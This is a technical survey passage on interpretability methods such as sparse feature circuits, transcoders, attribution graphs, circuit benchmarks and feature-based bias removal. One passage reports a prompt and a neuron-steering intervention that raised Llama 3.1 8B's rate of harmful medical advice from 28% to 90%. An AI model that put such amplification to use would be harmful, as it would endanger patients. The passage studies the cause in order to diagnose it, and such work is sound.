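Marks and colleagues filter links the same way as nodes, keeping those whose average effect exceeds a second threshold in absolute value. Because they use absolute values, the circuit includes nodes that push the model towards wrong answers. The thresholds were 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for links in the Pythia biography classifier, and 0.5 and 0.05 in several of the Gemma circuits.

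They picked these thresholds by hand to leave few enough nodes for a person to label. How strict a threshold is also depends on the units of the output measure, so 0.1 may be strict for one circuit and lenient for another. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the Gemma circuits had only one node before layer 13.

Another option is to fix the size of the circuit instead of the minimum effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced *edge attribution patching*, which scores every link in the model by attribution patching and keeps the $k$ links with the largest absolute scores. The method doesn't work with some output measures, including a natural choice, the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predictions are from the original model's. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero before any edit, so every gradient is zero and the links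 can't be ranked.

Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate for the verb-agreement texts, which follow a template, and sum over positions for the biographies. Keeping positions separate lets the circuit show information moving from one word to another. The summed graph cannot show where in the text a feature acts, but the sum estimates the net effect of setting a feature to zero at every token, which is the edit they plan to make.

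### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit found this way is a hypothesis, because the method estimates every effect separately and the thresholds discard many small ones. To test it, Marks and colleagues run the model with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Write $m(C)$ for the average output measure when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, $m(M)$ for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every node at its average. The *faithfulness* of the circuit is

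$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is 0 when every node in the model is set to its average, because the model then keeps general information about the task but has none about the particular text. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's average score.

*Completeness* applies the same formula to the model without the circuit, $F(M \setminus C)$. Despite the name, a low score is good, because it means little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed.

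Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4.0 logits on average, and by 0.5 when every node is set to its mean value. If the circuit alone scores 3.3, its faithfulness is $2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8$. If the rest of the model scores 1.2, completeness is $0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2$.

The two scores do not have to add up to 1. If the rest of the model scored 2.6 instead, completeness would be 0.6, and most of the behaviour would remain without the circuit. This could happen if the model had a backup mechanism like the one in GPT-2 small. Completeness matters more for an edit, because a circuit can faithfully reproduce a classifier's use of gender while other features carry the same signal.

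Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that make the right answer less likely. Because $m(C)$ is an average, a circuit that overshoots on some texts and undershoots on others can still score 1.

### Verb agreement in Pythia and Gemma

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on four kinds of sentence, using the pairs with singular and plural subjects described in the previous section.

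| Structure | Example | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

The last two are harder because another noun comes between the subject and its verb. In the third example, the verb has to match "athlete", even though "managers" is closer.

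On held-out pairs, feature circuits with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B explained most of the behaviour. It took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance, even with every SAE error left in place. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

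The comparison favours features over neurons partly because of how it counts nodes. An SAE error counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely damaged performance and lowered the faithfulness that even a large circuit could reach.

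Their measurements of SAE quality suggest a reason. Replacing one layer of Pythia's residual stream with its SAE reconstruction raises the model's next-word loss by between 0.24 and 0.58, depending on the layer. The same replacement raises the loss by at most 0.05 for an attention output and at most 0.15 for an MLP output. Much of the information the model uses to predict the next word is therefore in the part of the residual stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which nobody can label.

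The test also leaves out the first third of each circuit. Early nodes often respond to particular words, and the held-out texts contain different words from those used to find the circuit. Leaving these nodes out avoids penalising the circuit for this difference, but the test then does not cover how the circuit first detects whether a noun is singular or plural.

The advantage over neurons has also narrowed since. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons inside the MLPs to reproduce the behaviour on these tasks.

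### Reading one of the circuits

Marks and colleagues had to label each node by hand to see how the models handle agreement across a relative clause, so they chose thresholds that gave small circuits. The Pythia circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit has 223, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21.

Both circuits contain two pathways. In "The girl that the teacher sees has", features in the first pathway detect that "girl" is singular and then promote singular verbs in general. The second pathway starts the same way, but it also uses features that detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends. The model uses these features to move the information about "girl" to the end of the clause, at "sees", where it predicts "has" or "have".

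Gemma also has a set of features that track whether the current noun phrase is singular or plural. They stay active on every token until the phrase ends and promote matching verbs, most strongly at the last token.

In each model, this circuit shares over 85% of its features with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase. The models apparently treat these two grammatically distinct structures in much the same way. This circuit overlaps less with the circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause.

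The pathways are a plausible account of the behaviour, but with a faithfulness of 0.21 they leave most of it unexplained. Some of the nodes are also SAE errors, which Marks and colleagues could label only by their position or by the features around them. The 86-node circuit is nearly as large as the 100-node circuits that explained most of Pythia's behaviour. The results for the 100-node circuits are averages over all four structures, though, and agreement across a relative clause probably needs a larger circuit than the other structures do.

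### Transcoders

An SAE splits the activations at one place in the model into features, but it does not simplify the computation between that place and the next. If an MLP lies between two features, the link between them passes through all of the MLP's neurons, and the gradient that measures the link changes from text to text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda say in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that the resulting circuits either are too large to work with or fail to separate what the model does in general from what it does on one text.

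Their alternative, the *transcoder*, replaces the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output using a wide layer of features, few of which are active at once. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of cell biology, gives the training loss as

$$L = \lVert \hat{y} - \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

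where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The only difference from the SAE loss is the target, which is the MLP's output instead of the transcoder's own input.

Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the stream and writes another to it. If an upstream feature with activation $z_u$ writes $v_u$ and a downstream feature reads $e_d$, the upstream feature contributes $z_u\,(v_u \cdot e_d)$ to the downstream one through the stream. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed for each pair of features. With $v_u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_d = (1, 0.5)$, the dot product is 1.0, so the upstream feature contributes 2.0 on a text where its activation is 2 and 0.3 on a text where its activation is 0.3.

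Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP, so it introduces some error, and it does not explain attention.

The fixed weights can also mislead, because a large weight between two features has no effect if they are never active on the same text. *Circuit Tracing* describes a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest weights connect it to features that have no clear relation to games or are hard to interpret. Weighting each link by how often the two features are active together revealed many more sensible connections, but this measure depends heavily on the activation statistics and works poorly for features that suppress one another.

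### Attribution graphs

The main method in *Circuit Tracing* builds on transcoders to explain a single answer to a single prompt. Its *cross-layer transcoder* lets each feature read from the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. The Anthropic researchers trained versions with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

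When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had deliberately chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they make the match exact by adding back the transcoder's errors. They also freeze the normalisation scales and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from every other token.

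With these values frozen, the input to each feature is an exact sum of the links into it:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an upstream feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its weight on this prompt. The resulting *attribution graph* also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs.

For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and the three paths converge on features that promote "DAG".

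Full graphs can have millions of links, so the method prunes them. The default settings cut the number of nodes to about a tenth and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers measure explained behaviour by how much of the input to important nodes comes from labelled parts of the graph instead of errors or pruned nodes. They call this measure completeness too, but a higher score is better here.

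They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, reversing the sign of the features for "ends in 6" made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. Doing the same to "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected if it had added two numbers ending in 6. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. The same changes in the frozen and original models had effects in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

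The biggest gap is attention, because the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that its main role is to direct attention. Sparse feature circuits do not freeze attention, so a feature's estimated effect includes any change it causes in where the model attends, but their graphs do not show that change as a separate step.

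A cross-layer feature can also hide steps that the model takes. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph made with ordinary transcoders showed seven Copenhagen features activating one another in successive layers. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but less like the model, because the longer chain also included Denmark features that reinforced the Copenhagen ones. When Anthropic released its software for open models, it said the graphs only "partially" show the steps behind an output.

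### Circuits that depend on position

Many automatic methods add up a component's effects over all token positions before deciding whether to include it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two resulting errors. A link with an effect of $+100$ at one position and $-100$ at another gets a total of zero, although it matters at both. A link with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

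To see how common the first error is, they ranked the links in GPT-2 small on the name task twice, with and without cancellation. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of links, while rankings made the same way from different subsets of the data disagreed on only 3.9%. The second error changed the top of the ranking by a similar amount.

Haklay and colleagues' method scores each link separately at each position, including links that carry information between positions. An attention head combines three inputs: a query from its own token, and a key and a value from each token it can read. The method calculates how the head's output would change if one of these came from the altered text, and multiplies that change by the gradient. They tried the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 41. The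 position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer links than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

This is simple when all the texts have the same length and structure. When they differ, Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

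The spans still have to come in the same order in every text, and in web biographies they may not. The nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, so the method shows where a computation happens but not what each part represents. For the biography edit, it would be useful mainly for checking features whose effects cancel within a text.

### How the methods compare on a benchmark

The published faithfulness scores are hard to compare because each group chose its own tasks and circuit sizes. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), provides common tests. Its circuit tests use four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and four tasks: the name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

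The benchmark avoids the choice of threshold by testing each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's links to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the links, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - F(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero if circuits of every size behave like the full model. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at half of the sizes and 0.5 at the others gets a CPR of 1.0, which looks like a perfect match, but a CMD of 0.5. CMD is better for finding unwanted behaviour because it also counts components that make the model worse at the task.

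The table gives the distance for some of the methods, with lower scores being better:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, colours | Llama-3.1, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
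| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |

Marks and colleagues apply integrated gradients to activations. The version applied to inputs, described in the previous section, takes less compute and did best on average over both scores. The activation version was competitive on the distance but did much worse on Llama's science questions.

Exact patching often did worse than the estimates meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each link alone, while testing a circuit means removing many links at once. They also tested the methods on a model they had trained to use a known circuit. The activation version scored 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that every true link ranks above every false one. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores.

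In 2025 the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods, which raised the performance ratio for names in GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients on inputs. A ratio this far above 1 means that the circuits preferred the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, so they do not describe the model well.

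Another team noticed that some links help on one sample of the data and hurt on another, and dropped those links. The resulting circuits matched or beat the best earlier distances on several tasks, but their distance on Llama's colour questions was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A third method, which scores whole paths from input to output, reached a distance of 0.02 on names in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Users have to measure faithfulness each time, because a method that works on one model may not work on another.

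These circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs, so they test the ranking method behind sparse feature circuits but not the features. A separate part of the benchmark does test features, by measuring how well methods find where a model stores a concept chosen in advance. A method passes if swapping the part it selects between two texts changes the answer as expected for that concept. When the concept was the position of the right answer in colour questions given to Gemma-2-2B, a supervised search for directions succeeded 93% of the time at its best layer, compared with 84% for selecting from neurons and 65% for selecting from SAE features.

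Mueller and colleagues found that, across tasks, SAE features were generally no better than neurons for this purpose. All of these methods learned from examples built around the concept, which requires knowing what to look for. The benchmark does not test whether SAEs help people discover a concept that nobody has named, which is what the biography edit uses them for.

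## Finding circuits for behaviours nobody specified

The search for every circuit described so far began with a behaviour that a person had picked, such as verb agreement or telling professors from nurses. This approach misses any behaviour nobody thinks of, because nobody collects texts for it. The gap is serious because the method is meant to find signals nobody intended.

*Position* argues that SAEs should be most useful for this problem. Their negative results come from tasks that start with a known concept, but SAEs can also find concepts that nobody has named. One proposed use is auditing models for unknown concepts that bias their outputs.

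Marks and colleagues tried to automate the choice of behaviour as well. Their pipeline takes a large collection of general text called the Pile, groups the model's predictions by how the model made them, and computes a circuit for each group. They ran it only on Pythia-70M.

### From predictions to clusters

The pipeline works on pairs of a context and the token that follows it. Marks and colleagues kept only pairs on which Pythia's loss was below 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment, which means it gave the right token a probability above about 90% or 74%. They also dropped any pair whose last context token and next token had appeared side by side earlier in the text, because Pythia can predict those by copying.

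They then turned each pair into a vector that describes how the model made the prediction, and tried several kinds:

- the activations of neurons or SAE features, either at the last few tokens or summed over the context;
- the estimated indirect effects of those neurons or features on the loss;
- the gradient of the prediction with respect to the model's parameters, an idea from earlier work by one of them, Eric Michaud, and others.

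The gradient vector is $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the context and $y$ for the next token. Two texts on unrelated subjects can have similar gradients if the model relies on the same parameters for both, so the groups can reflect shared mechanisms instead of shared topics.

For most kinds of vector, they used spectral clustering, which groups items based on a table of pairwise similarities. If $C_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the similarity is

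$$\hat{C}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(C_{ij})}{\pi}$$

This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. With 8,192 pairs, the table has about 67 million entries. They used 100,000 pairs for the gradients, which would need a table of ten billion entries, so they switched to k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They first compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection.

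Marks and colleagues then compute a circuit for each cluster as they did for the biography classifier. They set features to zero and measure the loss, this time on predicting the next token.

### Counting, and the word "to"

Cluster 382 contains sequences that count upwards. One example is a set of installation instructions with "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", where the model has to predict the "4" after the next "Step". Another is a line of code that lists the numbers from 1 to 8.

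The circuit begins with features for particular number tokens, such as "3", and continues with features that also cover "iii" and "Three". General succession features in layer 3 promote the next item in many sequences, including "A, B, C" and "I, II, III". The circuit also has narrow copying features that each handle one number. One becomes active when the current word appeared earlier with a 3 after it, as "Step" did, and passes on information about that 3. Together with a succession feature, this produces "4". The most active feature in layer 5 is also narrow, promoting "4" after "3" in lists where each item starts with the same words.

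The circuit suggests that Pythia's ability to count consists partly of separate rules for individual numbers, so the model might do worse on a number that has no such rule. From the examples alone, a reader would probably conclude that the ability is general. Copying is also part of the mechanism, even though the filter had removed every prediction that copying alone could explain.

Cluster 475 contains texts in which the next word is "to" and a verb follows, such as "whether the defendant should be allowed to" and "would like Britain to". The circuit first detects verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "require" and "remember". It then splits into two routes. One detects words that "to" can follow directly, such as "excited" in "They were excited to". The other detects the object of a verb, such as "us" in "They asked us to". Both routes affect the output in layer 5 without fully merging.

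The examples in this cluster all end in the same word, but the model has two ways of predicting it. An edit that ablates the features used in one would leave the other intact. A classifier could likewise pick up gender from pronouns in one way and from first names in another.

### Thousands of circuits without labels

The pipeline produced thousands of clusters and circuits, which anyone can browse online. The circuits in the browser have no labels, and Marks and colleagues annotated only a few by hand. They call evaluating the clusters and circuits an important open problem. Marks later described this part of the work as "pretty slapdash" and said that not all of the discovered behaviours seemed real and that there was no good way to measure the quality of the results.

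The two annotated clusters also each mix several mechanisms, although the clustering was meant to group predictions that the model makes by similar ones. Still, the pipeline found succession and copying without any curated examples, and researchers had already documented both in attention heads.

The confidence filter excludes much of what an auditor would want to find. Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 60% of the time. This prediction falls below even the looser limit of 74%, so it would never enter a cluster. The filter also removes every wrong prediction, including any caused by bias.

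### Labelling circuits automatically

To make a circuit readable, researchers usually group features with similar roles into *supernodes*, with names such as "Texas" or "say a capital". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that this can take one to two hours per graph. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take six months to a year of full-time work.

Their alternative is to have a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. Processing a graph with 40 to 80 features this way costs about five cents. For 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found a supernode for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. Suppressing those supernodes made the right answer less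 likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

Patel and colleagues also compared the method's groupings with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model was given a description of a supernode and ten features, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the supernode. It was right 67% of the time for human groupings and 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groupings of similar size. This test measures whether a description fits the supernode's features, but a description can fit and still be too vague to explain anything. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to capture how the model is known to do the calculation.

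The texts that activate a feature most strongly may also be a poor guide to its role in a particular circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead names features from their responses to short test prompts related to the original question. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to measure which input words drive each neuron in their small circuits and which output words it promotes. The method would also work for features.

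To group components, they compute the similarity $a$ of each pair's inputs and the similarity $c$ of its outputs, replace negative values with zero, and take the harmonic mean, $2ac/(a+c)$. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, an ordinary average gives 0.5, but the harmonic mean gives 0.18. Components that respond to the same words but have different effects therefore tend to fall into different groups.

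A language model then writes candidate descriptions for each group, and another model predicts the group's behaviour from each description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour. On eight known groups, the language model's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, about the same as a human expert's, while its descriptions of outputs scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the language model because Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of its 20 candidates.

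They also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, the user complains of "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Doubling the activations of a group of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised this to 90%, and setting them to zero lowered it to 12%. The harmful behaviour was already known, but nobody had to guess in advance that this word was part of the cause.

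However, one automatic label was misleading. Setting a group called "urgent medication reminders" to zero stopped the harmful answers completely, but Arora and colleagues think the group handles following instructions in general. Someone who trusted the label might remove the group as a narrow fix and damage much more of the model.

### AI agents as investigators

A label based on stored examples is a hypothesis that a researcher would normally test with further experiments. Several groups have built AI agents to run such experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for patching activations and inspecting attention, along with the components of six published circuits. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched those of the human experts. But its explanations were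 no better overall than those produced in a single pass over a fixed set of results.

Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked the model about the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed specific attention heads and their roles without running any experiments. To test how much this mattered, they mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. The explanations got much worse only once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix. This suggests the agent was using the evidence to some extent, but memory could explain why smaller amounts of shuffled data had less effect.

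The published answers are sometimes wrong too. One attention head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous token", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends, separately swap those that determine what it writes, and average the resulting changes in predictions to get a distance between the heads. A grouping's score ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are closer to their own group than to others. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The clustering pipeline lacked such a measure, but this one compares attention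 heads, and SAE features have no comparable weights to swap inside the model.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the memory problem by using 84 small models whose circuits are known by construction. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. The table gives the results for four underlying models, with description quality scored from 0 to 1.

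| Model | Right type of role | Description quality | Right overall task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Most failures came later, when code crashed or tests did not check the whole claim. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often could not run them. Without the prescribed steps, a general coding agent intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases and otherwise relied on observation or guessed from the examples.

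The agent based on Claude correctly explained eight of ten components in a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, while the one based on Gemini got seven wrong. Gemini often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. An auditor could make the same mistake with a feature that correlates with gender but has no effect on the model's decision.

These agents all start from a circuit that someone else has found. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a search step, in which an agent writes sets of prompts and looks for features that separate them. The agent found language-specific features and safety-relevant ones.

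### Has a search found an unexpected demographic dependency?

None of these circuit searches has reported one. Patel and colleagues came closest to an open-ended search when they labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model rate how interesting each was. They reviewed ten and found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. In the other, the model considered several Academy Award categories at once. The thousands of Pythia circuits have no labels, so one of them could involve gender or race without anyone having noticed.

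A search that uses only inputs and outputs has been more successful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show a language model 30 examples of a task, such as screening résumés, and ask it which concepts might sway a decision. Another model writes two versions of each résumé that differ in one concept. The search reports the concept if decisions flip significantly more often in one direction than the other and the model screening the résumés rarely gives the concept as a reason.

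In hiring, this search found a preference that nobody had specified. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, accepted 4 percentage points more candidates when their résumés showed more Spanish ability, although the job description included no language requirement. A follow-up test suggested that the preference was partly about ethnicity or culture, not just about speaking another language. The search also found effects of gender and race, but these are less surprising because Arcuschin and colleagues tell the model that proposes concepts to pay special attention to protected attributes.

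Their method can test only concepts that a language model proposes, and it does not locate the cause inside the model being tested. Clustering a model's internal activity avoids both limitations, but the circuit searches above used general text and test questions, not hiring or lending decisions.

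## Judging which features are irrelevant to the task

The size of a feature's effect does not show whether the feature is relevant to the task, so Marks and colleagues judged relevance by hand for each feature they could interpret. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit to be irrelevant.

### What an inspector looks at

They read the features on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows, for each feature, the passages of general text on which it is most active, with the activating tokens highlighted, and the output tokens it promotes. Neuronpedia computes this list of output tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token, so the list leaves out anything that later layers do with the feature.

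The circuit also shows what activates a feature and what the feature activates in turn. Suppose a feature in a late layer is active on ordinary words such as "graduated" and "lives", but only in biographies of women. It is hard to tell from the passages alone what the feature does. If its strongest incoming links are from features for "she" and "her", it probably carries information about gender to later words.

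Some of Gemma's features are hard to judge because they are active mainly on the special token that marks the start of a text, and the tokens they promote are uninformative. Their effects on the output can still be large. Marks and colleagues did not try to label these features and left them switched on, so any gender information in them remains after the edit.

They also tried to inspect neurons in the same way but gave up. One influential neuron responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether it had more to do with gender or profession.

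### Judging features from the gender classifier

Most of the features in the Pythia circuit are easy to judge, because many just detect gendered pronouns or names. A feature that detects "he" has no bearing on whether someone is a professor, so it is removed, like the "née" feature. A feature that is active on passages about science and academia is relevant to the task, like the "nurse" feature, because such language is evidence of a profession.

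A feature that responds to both gender and profession is harder to judge. For example, its top passages might all describe female nurses and midwives, and it might promote both "her" and "midwife". The inspector can look for passages that separate gender from profession, such as ones about male nurses and female engineers. The inspector should keep the feature if it is active only on the male nurses, because it then tracks nursing, and remove it if it is active only on the female engineers, because it then tracks gender.

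If a feature is active on both gender-related and nursing-related text, keeping it lets the classifier use gender, but ablating it removes part of the nursing signal. Ablating it is better if other nursing features remain, because retraining the probe on them can make up for the loss. If this is the only nursing feature, the retrained probe may have none left to use.

This check requires texts from outside the ambiguous set. In the discussion *Hard DBIC*, a commenter argued that reading features on general text brings back some of the disambiguating data that SHIFT is supposed to do without. One of SHIFT's authors disagreed, expecting the features to be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous inputs alone. That is plausible for a feature that detects single words, since "she" and "nurse" are different tokens even when they always occur in the same biography. It is less so for the mixed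 feature, because only biographies of male nurses or female engineers can separate its response to gender from its response to profession.

### Choosing by hand, by language model or by probe

A person does not have to make every judgement. The options differ mainly in what the user must already have:

| Who or what selects | Requirements | Works if nobody has named the unwanted signal |
|---|---|---|
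| A person | Readable features, a description of the task, time to read each feature | Yes |
| A language model | The same evidence as text, a description of the task, some hand-labelled features to check it against | Yes |
| A probe for the unwanted attribute | Labels for that attribute on texts where it varies independently of the task, a choice of how many features to remove | No |

Marks and colleagues caution that feature labels may vary with the annotator and the task. A common error in their rating study was to label features by topic, such as "text about politics", and miss grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns". An annotator could similarly label a feature "biographies" when it is active only on pronouns in biographies.

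Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude is given the five passages that activate the feature most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five tokens the feature promotes most. It summarises both, discusses its decision, and scores the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. A 4 means most of the evidence clearly relates to the concept, and a 1 means single tokens relate to it distantly. In one of the prompt's four worked examples, a feature for broadcasting words scores 4 for "filmmaker" and 0 for "gender" and "nurse".

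The procedure ablates the features with the largest effects that the model rates as unrelated to the wanted concept. If the model wrongly rates a feature related to nursing as unrelated, the classifier loses a feature it should use. Karvonen and colleagues found that the model often made this mistake, so they count any score of 1 or more as related. This rule would keep the mixed feature for female nurses.

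To check the model, they labelled 60 examples by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. For example, if they agree on 80% of features and would agree on 64% by chance, kappa is $0.16/0.36 = 0.44$. The actual kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Karvonen and colleagues call anything above 0.4 reasonable, but they had already revised the prompt in response to disagreements on their labelled examples, so agreement on new features could be lower.

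The automatic alternative trains a probe to predict the unwanted attribute and removes the features that contribute most to it. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot P)\,(\bar{f}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{f}_{\text{neg}})$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the probe's weight vector, and the bars denote the feature's average activation on texts with and without the attribute. Suppose a pronoun feature has a dot product of 0.5 with a gender probe and average activations of 1.2 in women's biographies and 0.2 in men's. Its contribution is 0.5. A feature for dates that averages 3 in both groups contributes nothing.

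This takes seconds once the activations are stored, but it requires knowing the signal in advance, and SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge. It also cannot use the ambiguous set. Every woman there is a nurse, so a probe trained to predict gender would have the same labels as the profession classifier. Marks and colleagues used a similar selection, based on the balanced set, only as a benchmark for the features they chose themselves, which did about as well.

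Karvonen and colleagues found that the language model rated as interpretable most of the features picked by the probe for the unwanted attribute. They also scored many SAEs by how well ablation removed the unwanted signal, with and without the language model's filter, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. This supports using the faster version, without the filter, to compare SAEs, but the two versions may still remove different features, because different sets of features can produce similar scores.

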